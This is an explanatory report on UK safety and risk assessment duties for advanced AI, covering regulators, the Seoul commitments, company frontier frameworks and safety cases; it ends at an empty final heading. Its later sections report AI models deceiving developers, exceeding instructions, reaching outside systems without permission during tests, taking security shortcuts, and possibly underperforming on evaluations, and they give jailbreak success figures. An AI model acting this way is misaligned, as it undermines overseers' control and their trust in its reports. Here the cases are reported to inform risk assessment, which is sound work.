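# UK safety and risk assessment requirements for advanced AI systems

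## Which UK rules and bodies cover an advanced AI system

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence and no regulator dedicated to AI. The assessments an organisation must make before it releases or uses an AI system depend on the type of organisation, what the system does and where people use it. For example, a hospital and a bank that build on the same model may answer to different bodies under different Acts.

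An advanced AI system is a product or service built on a highly capable general-purpose model, together with the instructions, tools, data and safeguards around it. The developer trains and releases the model. The deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to the public, and most organisations that have to write an assessment are only deployers. Official papers sometimes define these roles differently. The glossary to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a policy paper from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also counts a firm that only adapts someone else's model as a developer.

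Ministers have chosen this arrangement. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd argued that AI has too many uses for one set of rules, and that existing regulators already know the risks in their own sectors. The government therefore regulates most AI "at the point of use". In a parliamentary answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, now the Minister for AI, named data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already apply. In an earlier answer with the same title (Narayan, 2025), he extended this approach to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

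Two parliamentary committees have criticised the current rules. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Neither report seems likely to change the law soon. The technology-law society SCL noted in *King's Speech 2026* (2026) that the government's programme of bills for 2026 contained no AI bill. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers want common international safeguards before any domestic law.

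Much of the official writing on AI is guidance, so anyone carrying out an assessment has to check whether a court or regulator can enforce each document. Acts and regulations are binding once they are in force. Bills and committee recommendations are not binding. Codes of practice and white papers mostly aren't either, although a regulator may well consider them when deciding whether an organisation took reasonable care.

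### What a risk assessment contains

A risk assessment has much the same parts under each statute, though the wording differs. An online shop that sells kitchen appliances, for example, might want an AI assistant to answer customers' questions, look up their orders and issue refunds.

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as the assistant giving a customer somebody else's address. Its risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. To estimate the likelihood, the shop's staff might run 2,000 trial conversations, including some written to trick the assistant, and find that it gives away an address in four of them. The shop then assesses severity. A leaked address is a nuisance for most people but could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner, so the shop would be wrong to score the harm by the average case.

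The shop then adds a safeguard, a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. It restricts the order-lookup tool to the record of the logged-in customer. Staff repeat the 2,000 trials and find no leaks. This is good evidence that the safeguard works, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the trials are independent and real customers behave like the trial ones. The restriction also may not protect customers who share accounts or lose their passwords. The risk that remains after the safeguard is called the residual risk.

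Someone has to accept the residual risk. In a good assessment, that is a named person with the authority to refuse it, perhaps the operations director here, because when no one is named, no one tends to take responsibility. That person signs and dates the decision and records what would reopen it, such as a new model version or a first real leak.

This exercise would not show whether the underlying model could help someone write malicious software, and the shop cannot find that out itself. Model tests examine what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, whatever product it ends up in. The developer runs such tests, and for some models so does the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. An assessment of a system in use examines what will happen to particular people in a particular setting. A good result in one does not guarantee a good result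 in the other. A model that passed every test can still leak addresses if the shop connects it carelessly to its customer database, and a model with dangerous knowledge may do little harm if people can use it only through a booking form that accepts nothing but dates.

UK law applies mainly to AI systems in use. Regulators told a parliamentary committee that their powers over AI cover only the use case and its deployment, Computer Weekly reported. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *AI regulation in the UK* that this creates a difficulty because the models cut across every sector, unlike the regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected more strongly that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risk. The appliance shop, for example, has to answer for the assistant's behaviour but knows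 less about the model than anyone else in the supply chain.

### The five principles of 2023

The nearest thing the UK has to a common standard for AI is a list of five principles. The government of Rishi Sunak published them on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They are, in the wording that the safety professionals' body IOSH gave in *Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023), with a plain gloss on each:

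- safety, security and robustness: the system works reliably and resists attack, and someone manages its risks carefully;
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people can learn that an organisation is using AI, and can get an explanation that suits the stakes;
- fairness: the system does not discriminate unlawfully or undercut people's legal rights;
- accountability and governance: identifiable people oversee the system and answer for it;
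- contestability and redress: a person whom a decision harms can challenge it.

The white paper addressed these principles to regulators. Ministers preferred using existing regulators to creating a new one for AI. The UK government's announcement, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, described this as a plan to "empower existing regulators" and named the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority. Each was to interpret the principles within its own remit, so fairness would mean something different to the data protection regulator than to a regulator of banks. In February 2024 DSIT asked several regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April that year, issued guidance on applying the principles, and put £10 million towards regulators' technical skills. It was also setting up a central team to watch for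 risks that fall between sectors.

The white paper's five principles have weak standing today. GOV.UK now labels the paper as a publication of the 2022 to 2024 Conservative government. On 28 January 2026 the science secretary wrote to 19 regulators. Another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), says the letters requested plans by May 2026 for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation", followed by yearly reports on how each regulator's approach had helped innovation and growth. Narayan's account of the letters does not mention the five principles.

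Parliament never made the principles a legal duty. In the June 2026 debate, Lord Harper, a member of the government that wrote them, called for a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt such principles. He also pressed Baroness Lloyd on why the present government had dropped its own plan for cross-sector legislation. According to Parallel Parliament's record, she replied by restating the case for regulation at the point of use. The principles are still sensible headings for a checklist, but no regulator can fine a company for breaching one. An unfair system becomes unlawful when it breaches a law such as the Equality Act or data protection law, and the assessment should cite that law.

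### Who is responsible since July 2026

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for most AI policy until the summer of 2026, when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, describes the changes. Another department may now be responsible for older DSIT documents.

The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector, and AISI. Its new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet contains both AISI and an AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister, while Narayan leads it as minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and promote growth,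 whereas AISI looks for dangers. In September, Jade Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no new legal powers. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October (Narayan, 2026). By June it had tested over 30 models, but developers give it access voluntarily. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent the preceding weeks working with the AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. A regulator with a statutory right of access would not need to negotiate for it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly concluded in November that voluntary cooperation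 does not guarantee access or the disclosure of incidents, and provides no way to resolve disagreements between AISI and a company about whether a model is safe.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is responsible for online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service. The former business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, has taken on science and innovation, and Narayan holds his post jointly there and in the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet does not list a new department for data protection policy. For most assessments this gap matters less than it may seem, because the reorganisation moved officials and ministers but did not change the regulators' statutes.

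The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber security but does not enforce it. It monitors how frontier models can help attackers, and has published findings with AISI on Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic. It is also working with AISI and the digital department on plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. In October, Narayan described the plans as "first steps".

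Regulators enforce the rules, and four of them handle most of the work on digital services: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data, Ofcom for online safety, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for competition and consumers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for finance. Since 2020 they have met in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The law firm Lewis Silkin says in *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) that the forum has played an important part in shaping Britain's approach to AI. But the forum is voluntary, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

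Regulators may be limited more by funding than by the law. Computer Weekly reported that regulators told Parliament that the Equality Act already covers most AI discrimination but that they lack capacity, so much of their enforcement follows complaints or harm. A regulator's silence therefore does not mean approval, and an investigator may be the first outsider to read an organisation's risk assessment.

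### Finding the duties that apply

The table below starts from facts about the organisation and its system. Several rows usually apply at once.

| Triggering fact | Law or guidance | Body | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation trains and releases a frontier model | The developer's own safety commitments; access for government testers before release | AISI (not a regulator) | Voluntary |
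| The system uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018: a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts | ICO | Binding |
| The system takes significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement | UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | ICO | Binding |
| The system serves the public, or affects workers or job applicants | Equality Act 2010 | Equality and Human Rights Commission; courts and tribunals | Binding |
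| A public body uses the system | Public sector equality duty, in the same Act | Equality and Human Rights Commission; courts | Binding |
| Users can share content with one another, or search across many websites or databases | Online Safety Act 2023: risk assessments | Ofcom | Binding |
| Someone makes or supplies a tool for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Police and prosecutors | Binding once in force |
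| The system deals with consumers | Consumer protection law; CMA briefing on AI agents | CMA; trading standards | Law binding, briefing advisory |
| The organisation wants to protect an AI system from attack | AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | No enforcer | Voluntary |
| The organisation runs an essential service or certain digital services | Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Sector regulators; ICO | Binding; a bill would widen them |
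| The system has a medical purpose | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Binding |
| The system drives a vehicle | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Department for Transport and its agencies | Act passed; detailed rules to follow |
| A regulated financial firm uses the system | Existing rules on conduct, governance and operational risk | FCA; Prudential Regulation Authority | Binding |
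| Employees work with the system, or under its direction | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the 1999 management regulations: a workplace risk assessment | Health and Safety Executive; local authorities | Binding |
| A business sells a consumer product with AI inside it | General Product Safety Regulations 2005, plus any rules for that type of product | Office for Product Safety and Standards; trading standards | Binding |

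The finance row contains no AI statute. The Treasury maintained that firms must already manage AI risks under existing rules, in a reply to a parliamentary report that Regulation Tomorrow summarised in *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The vehicles row is less settled. Simmons & Simmons, in *AI View* (2026), expected the secondary legislation, which fills in the detail of an Act, in 2026 or 2027.

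Some proposals are close to becoming law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend the rules in the table's essential services row, was in the House of Lords in October 2026, and Narayan said the government was considering how to make it cover AI cyber risks and loss of control. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had tabled a clause giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Until Parliament passes such a clause and ministers bring it into force, the arrangements in the table's first row stay voluntary. The human rights committee's request for an AI Act and a new regulator is further from becoming law. The deadline for a government reply has passed without commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform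 inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### The appliance shop's assistant

The first row concerns the shop's supplier, because the shop did not train the model. The shop cannot make the supplier give AISI access, but it can ask what the supplier has tested and published, and choose another supplier if the answers are poor.

The shop is responsible for protecting personal data, because the assistant opens addresses and order histories. It has to decide whether the processing is likely to put people at high risk. Because the technology is new and some customers are vulnerable, it would be prudent to assume so and carry out a DPIA. If the assistant also refuses refunds on its own when it suspects fraud, the rules in the row on automated decisions may apply too. That depends on whether losing the refund is significant for the customer, which is more likely for an expensive item such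 as an oven.

Equality law applies because the shop serves the public. Some disabled customers will struggle with a chat window, and the business must make reasonable adjustments for them, which may mean keeping an easy way to reach a human. Buying the model from someone else is no defence, since organisations that deploy AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", according to the government's written evidence. Narayan confirmed in a hearing published by UK Parliament that this includes government departments.

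Consumer law applies to what a shop tells customers through an AI assistant. If the assistant wrongly tells a buyer that she has no rights over a broken oven, the shop has misled her. RPC's *Part 1* lists a March 2026 research briefing from the CMA that advises businesses on using AI agents. The briefing is not law, but a shop whose assistant can issue refunds has good reason to read it.

The cyber code is also voluntary, but it can bear on a binding duty. Data protection law requires suitable security for personal data, and the ICO has named adherence to the code among the measures that could help organisations defend against AI-powered attacks, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). An organisation that doesn't follow the code should at least be able to show what it did instead.

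The Online Safety Act probably does not cover this assistant, because it answers from the shop's own pages and customers cannot see one another's conversations. That could change, since the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations about AI services that people use to commit certain serious offences, and the definition is broad enough to include chatbots. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. The shop should review this row after that date.

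If the assistant settles the easy queries and passes only angry customers to the shop's staff, the staff's work becomes more stressful, and the workplace risk assessment must cover that. An employer with five or more staff must write down the assessment's significant findings. Product safety law does not cover the website assistant, but it would cover an oven with a built-in assistant that could turn on the heat. The finance row would apply if the assistant began to arrange credit or sell insurance.

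Four of these regimes clearly apply to the shop: data protection, equality, consumer and workplace safety law. Each has its own enforcers, and nobody outside the company is responsible for reading its assessments together. The shop would benefit from keeping one list of hazards and basing each legal document on it. Otherwise, the DPIA may describe a safeguard that is missing from the health and safety file.

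### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Data protection, online safety and financial regulation work in much the same way across the UK, but other rules differ, most of all in Northern Ireland. Most of the Equality Act does not extend there. Northern Ireland has its own anti-discrimination laws, which the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland oversees, and its own workplace safety legislation and executive. It also follows EU rules for many goods, including medical devices and general consumer products, under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement between the UK and the EU. A product such as an oven with an AI assistant may therefore need separate safety files for Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

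Scotland and Wales share the main equality and workplace statutes with England but set some duties for public bodies themselves. Their regulations require listed bodies to assess how policies affect equality, which the equivalent English regulations do not explicitly require. The health services are also separate, so approval procedures written for the NHS in England do not automatically apply elsewhere. Scotland also has its own AI strategy, which *The case for a human rights based approach to AI governance* (JustRight Scotland, 2023) describes as a commitment to trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI. Like the five principles, the strategy is policy, so a Scottish deployer's enforceable duties still come from the statutes in the table.

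## What developers of the most capable models are asked to assess

No UK statute requires the developer of a frontier model to assess the model's dangers before release. The nearest thing to a requirement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company that signed agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will find, measure and limit the severe risks of its models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

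Sixteen companies initially signed the commitments. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine American signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers, had not signed by the end of 2025, so UK businesses that download their open-weight models cannot rely on even these voluntary commitments.

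The commitments grew out of earlier guidance. In September 2023 the Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October, days before the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Officials brought out a paper of their own at the same time, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes nine practices. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", became the core of the Seoul text. It means deciding in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and what the company will do when a model acquires them. The other eight were:

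- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave);
- model reporting and information sharing;
- security controls, including protection of the model's trained parameters, or weights;
- channels for reporting vulnerabilities;
- ways of identifying AI-generated material;
- research on the risks of AI;
- monitoring for misuse;
- controls on training data.

Most of these reappear at Seoul in a single paragraph on existing good practice. Controls on training data do not.

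### The eight clauses

The commitments have eight numbered clauses. The right-hand column below contains suggestions for judging whether a company has kept them, and is not part of the commitments.

| Clause | What the company promises | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across the model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | A dated assessment of this version of the model, covering its safeguards as well as its abilities |
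| II | To set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close a model comes | A threshold so precise that two testers would agree on whether a model had crossed it |
| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | Safeguards matched to each threshold |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot keep risk below it | The name of whoever decides, and a record of a past decision |
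| V | To keep improving its assessments, thresholds and safeguards | A log of changes, with reasons |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Named people with time and authority |
| VII | To be open about all of this, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit | A published report on the model, and its date |
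| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in the assessment, "if at all" | The outside testers' names, and when they got access |

Clause IV is the strongest because it commits a company to give up a product. But it depends on the threshold in clause II, which the company picks itself, and a company that sets a very high threshold will rarely have to stop. Under the commitments, it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. "Could cause severe cyber harm" is too vague for that, but a tester could check whether a model "finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a fully updated browser without human help".

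The clauses commit companies to less cooperation with the British government than their origin suggests, and a company could keep all of them without giving AISI access to a model. Companies are to take account, where appropriate, of tests by their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters, and to share with those governments details that they cannot publish. Google's home government is that of the United States, although its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London.

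The commitments do not provide for inspection, complaints or penalties. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, finds that, as a result, the companies define the risks, choose the criteria for their own evaluations and revise the promises alone, and do not have to justify a safety decision in any forum. Some frameworks do now have legal consequences abroad. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, and developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. These laws give British customers no rights.

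### How one company turns the clauses into steps

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, uses "critical capability levels" as its main thresholds. These are the abilities at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. They cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and the use of AI to speed up AI research, together with the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A model reaches the level for cyber attacks when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

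Before Google DeepMind first releases a new model outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" on the kinds of cyberattack they fear most. They compare the results with an alert threshold, set below the critical level so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. If the model stays below the threshold and other evidence supports that result, the company treats the cyber risk as acceptable. If the model triggers the alert, staff and outside experts judge how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.

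A model that reaches the critical level needs two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect its weights from theft, at a level the company calls "2+", based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Deployment measures make the model harder to misuse, and include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and checking users' identities. Staff then test the safeguards, estimate the residual risk and write a safety case. An internal body decides whether to accept the risk, and the company may revisit that decision based on monitoring after release.

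The procedure follows clauses I to IV closely but gives Google DeepMind considerable discretion. When staff estimate residual risk, they may consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, another such model adds little risk, so the company may accept it more easily. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The company may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

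The framework also does not make clear who decides. It refers to "the appropriate governance function", and its one-paragraph governance section names no person or committee. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called this section thin and found limited external accountability.

OpenAI words its highest cyber threshold more concretely, in terms a tester could check. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a single high-level instruction. Differences like this make companies hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares thresholds for cyber, biological and AI research risks, describes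 the companies' choices as ad hoc and poorly justified. It also points out that one company's precautions achieve less if the others don't take similar ones.

### How reviewers score the frameworks

The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the results for consistency.

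The median company scored 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 and OpenAI second with 33, while Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap with known methods. The exception is risk analysis, where the best practices combined would score only 28 per cent. Six signatories, including Mistral AI, had published no framework.

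Some of the detailed results matter more than the ranking:

- Every company scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk it will tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.
- No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that it had not already listed.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document does badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also change with the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this review, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The review predates the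 current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks. Its findings on particular gaps are more useful than its totals because readers can check the published reasons for each score against the latest versions.

Companies can also loosen a framework after publishing it. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final August 2025 version did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. The Seoul commitments provide for frameworks to change (Clause V) and call for companies to explain the changes publicly.

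*Silent Revision* (2026) examines how often such explanations are missing. In one example, Anthropic removed a commitment on deleting model weights. It had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention that one. In another, a detailed passage on outside validation, audits by sampling and expert red-teaming was replaced by a sentence in a companion document saying that security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed. An assessor who relies on a framework should save a dated copy and compare it with the next version line by line.

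### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported in April that critics thought Google had broken promises it made at Seoul and to the US government. The safety report came out weeks after the model. In July the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether Google had complied. She answered, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was discussing the frameworks with all the major developers.

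On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. One of them, the former Defence Secretary Lord Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat the commitments as optional.

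Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that AISI and other outside testers performed safety checks on its models. It also told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the clause. Clause I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google may well have carried one out internally. Clause VII requires openness but sets no deadline, so a late report arguably still complies. Google had also labelled the March version "experimental", although PauseAI notes that anyone could use it for free. A model that the public can use has been deployed, whatever its label, and a safety report published weeks later does not help the people who used the model in the meantime. But the commitments do not settle the question, and no one is responsible for ruling on it.

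OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was to have been a major improvement at working without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A tendency to exceed instructions is especially serious in a model meant to work that way.

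Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Releasing a model that had crossed its highest cyber threshold is consistent with withholding one that had behaved badly in tests. Under clause IV, a company may release a dangerous model if its safeguards keep the residual risk low enough, and any safeguard is harder to trust when the model deceives its developers.

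OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, which meant giving up a product launch. But the company also chose the tests, set the threshold and announced the result itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that no private company should make it. A single case also doesn't show what a developer would do if a close rival were about to overtake it. In a policy passage reproduced in *Silent Revision*, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

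Some of the danger arises before anyone decides whether to release a model. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run. This is a good reason to read "as appropriate" in clause I narrowly and to expect an assessment during training as well.

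### What a safety case is

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its purpose is to explain why a model is safe enough to release, which a list of test results does not do.

Safety cases come from British high-hazard industries. Nuclear operators were early users, and the method became much better known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator be required to present a safety case, and regulations introduced this requirement in 1992. Until then, inspectors had largely checked platforms against detailed rules. Now the operator must explain why its own platform is safe, and cannot run it until the regulator accepts the explanation. Developers of medical software and driverless vehicles also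 write safety cases.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this platform can survive a gas leak in the pump room". The next level has smaller claims and an argument explaining why the top claim follows if they are all true. Engineers keep dividing the smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. This lets a critic point to the exact place where the reasoning fails. Engineers call a reason to doubt part of the tree a "defeater".

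AISI began working on safety cases for frontier models in 2024. Researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. AISI staff have since helped to sketch cases for models that do have such abilities. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: inability (the model cannot do the dangerous thing), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if it could), and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). The AISI papers are research, and no UK law requires a frontier developer to write a safety case.

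### A small safety case for cyber attacks

Suppose a developer wants to release a mid-range coding model through its own website. Its top claim is that, for the next six months, the model will give no meaningful help with a serious cyber attack. The developer needs to define "meaningful help" and "serious cyber attack". It might count an attack as serious if the attack interrupts an essential service or costs victims more than £10 million, and help as meaningful if it makes an attack noticeably more likely to succeed than a search engine and existing tools would.

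The published template lists the ways the model might cause harm, then the test tasks that stand in for them, and then the testing conditions and results. The case below follows the same order and adds a claim about how long the conclusion will remain valid. The percentages are invented and represent the developer's estimate of the chance that each claim is false.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it | Doubt |
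|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every important way in which the model could help an attacker | Reports on past attacks; a workshop with security experts | A kind of attack that nobody thought of | 5% |
| A model that fails the test tasks could not help with the real thing | Experts' comparison of the tasks with real attacks | An attacker who does the hard parts himself and needs help only with the easy ones | 5% |
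| The tests brought out everything the model can do | Runs with good tools, ample time and extra training | Better tools in an attacker's hands; a model that deliberately underperforms | 15% |
| The model failed the tasks | Logs and scores | Mistakes in scoring | 1% |
| Nothing important will change within six months | A fixed review date; monitoring of new tools | A new tool that makes the model far more capable | 4% |

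The top claim depends on all five supporting claims. The doubts add up to 30 per cent, so the developer can be at least 70 per cent confident that every claim holds. It cannot be more than 85 per cent confident, because the third claim alone carries a doubt of 15 per cent. If the five doubts are independent, the figure is about 73 per cent. The remaining 27 per cent is the chance that at least one claim fails and the size of the risk is unknown, rather than the chance of a serious attack.

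The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the tests brought out everything the model can do. A model may have an ability but fail the test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Attackers can also spend months on a model that the developer tested for days. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in its own evaluations, which it says must therefore be conservative.

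The table also shows what the developer should work on next. Running the same tasks another thousand times would strengthen the fourth claim, where the doubt is only 1 per cent. If the developer instead gave the model to an outside team with better tools and more time, and that team failed too, the doubt about the third claim might fall from 15 to 5 per cent. The minimum confidence would then rise from 70 to 80 per cent.

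Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found it difficult to put defensible numbers on confidence, but the attempt exposed weaknesses and improved the case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. They made the estimates easier to reproduce by having language models act as an expert panel that gives its views in several rounds, though the models may share the same blind spots.

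### When a model is too capable for an inability argument

For the most capable models, an inability argument about cyber attacks no longer works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The top claim in the small case above would be false for this model, so OpenAI had to argue instead that its safeguards were strong enough.

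A control argument also has weak points. On OpenAI's set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and refusal is only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for misuse, monitors high-risk accounts across conversations and limits who can use the most advanced cyber functions. The safety case depends on whether these other layers detect an attacker before an attempt succeeds, so an assessor should ask for tests of all the layers together.

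OpenAI also tested whether the model itself would attack systems it had no permission to access. In simulated tasks with a tempting shortcut through the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This result supports an alignment argument only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case only once a model has reached a critical level. Below that level, it requires only evaluations and its own analysis of them. But concluding that a model is below the level is also an inability argument, with the same weak branches as the small case above. A short safety case would be useful there too, because if that conclusion is wrong, the company won't add the stronger safeguards.

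### Objections to safety cases

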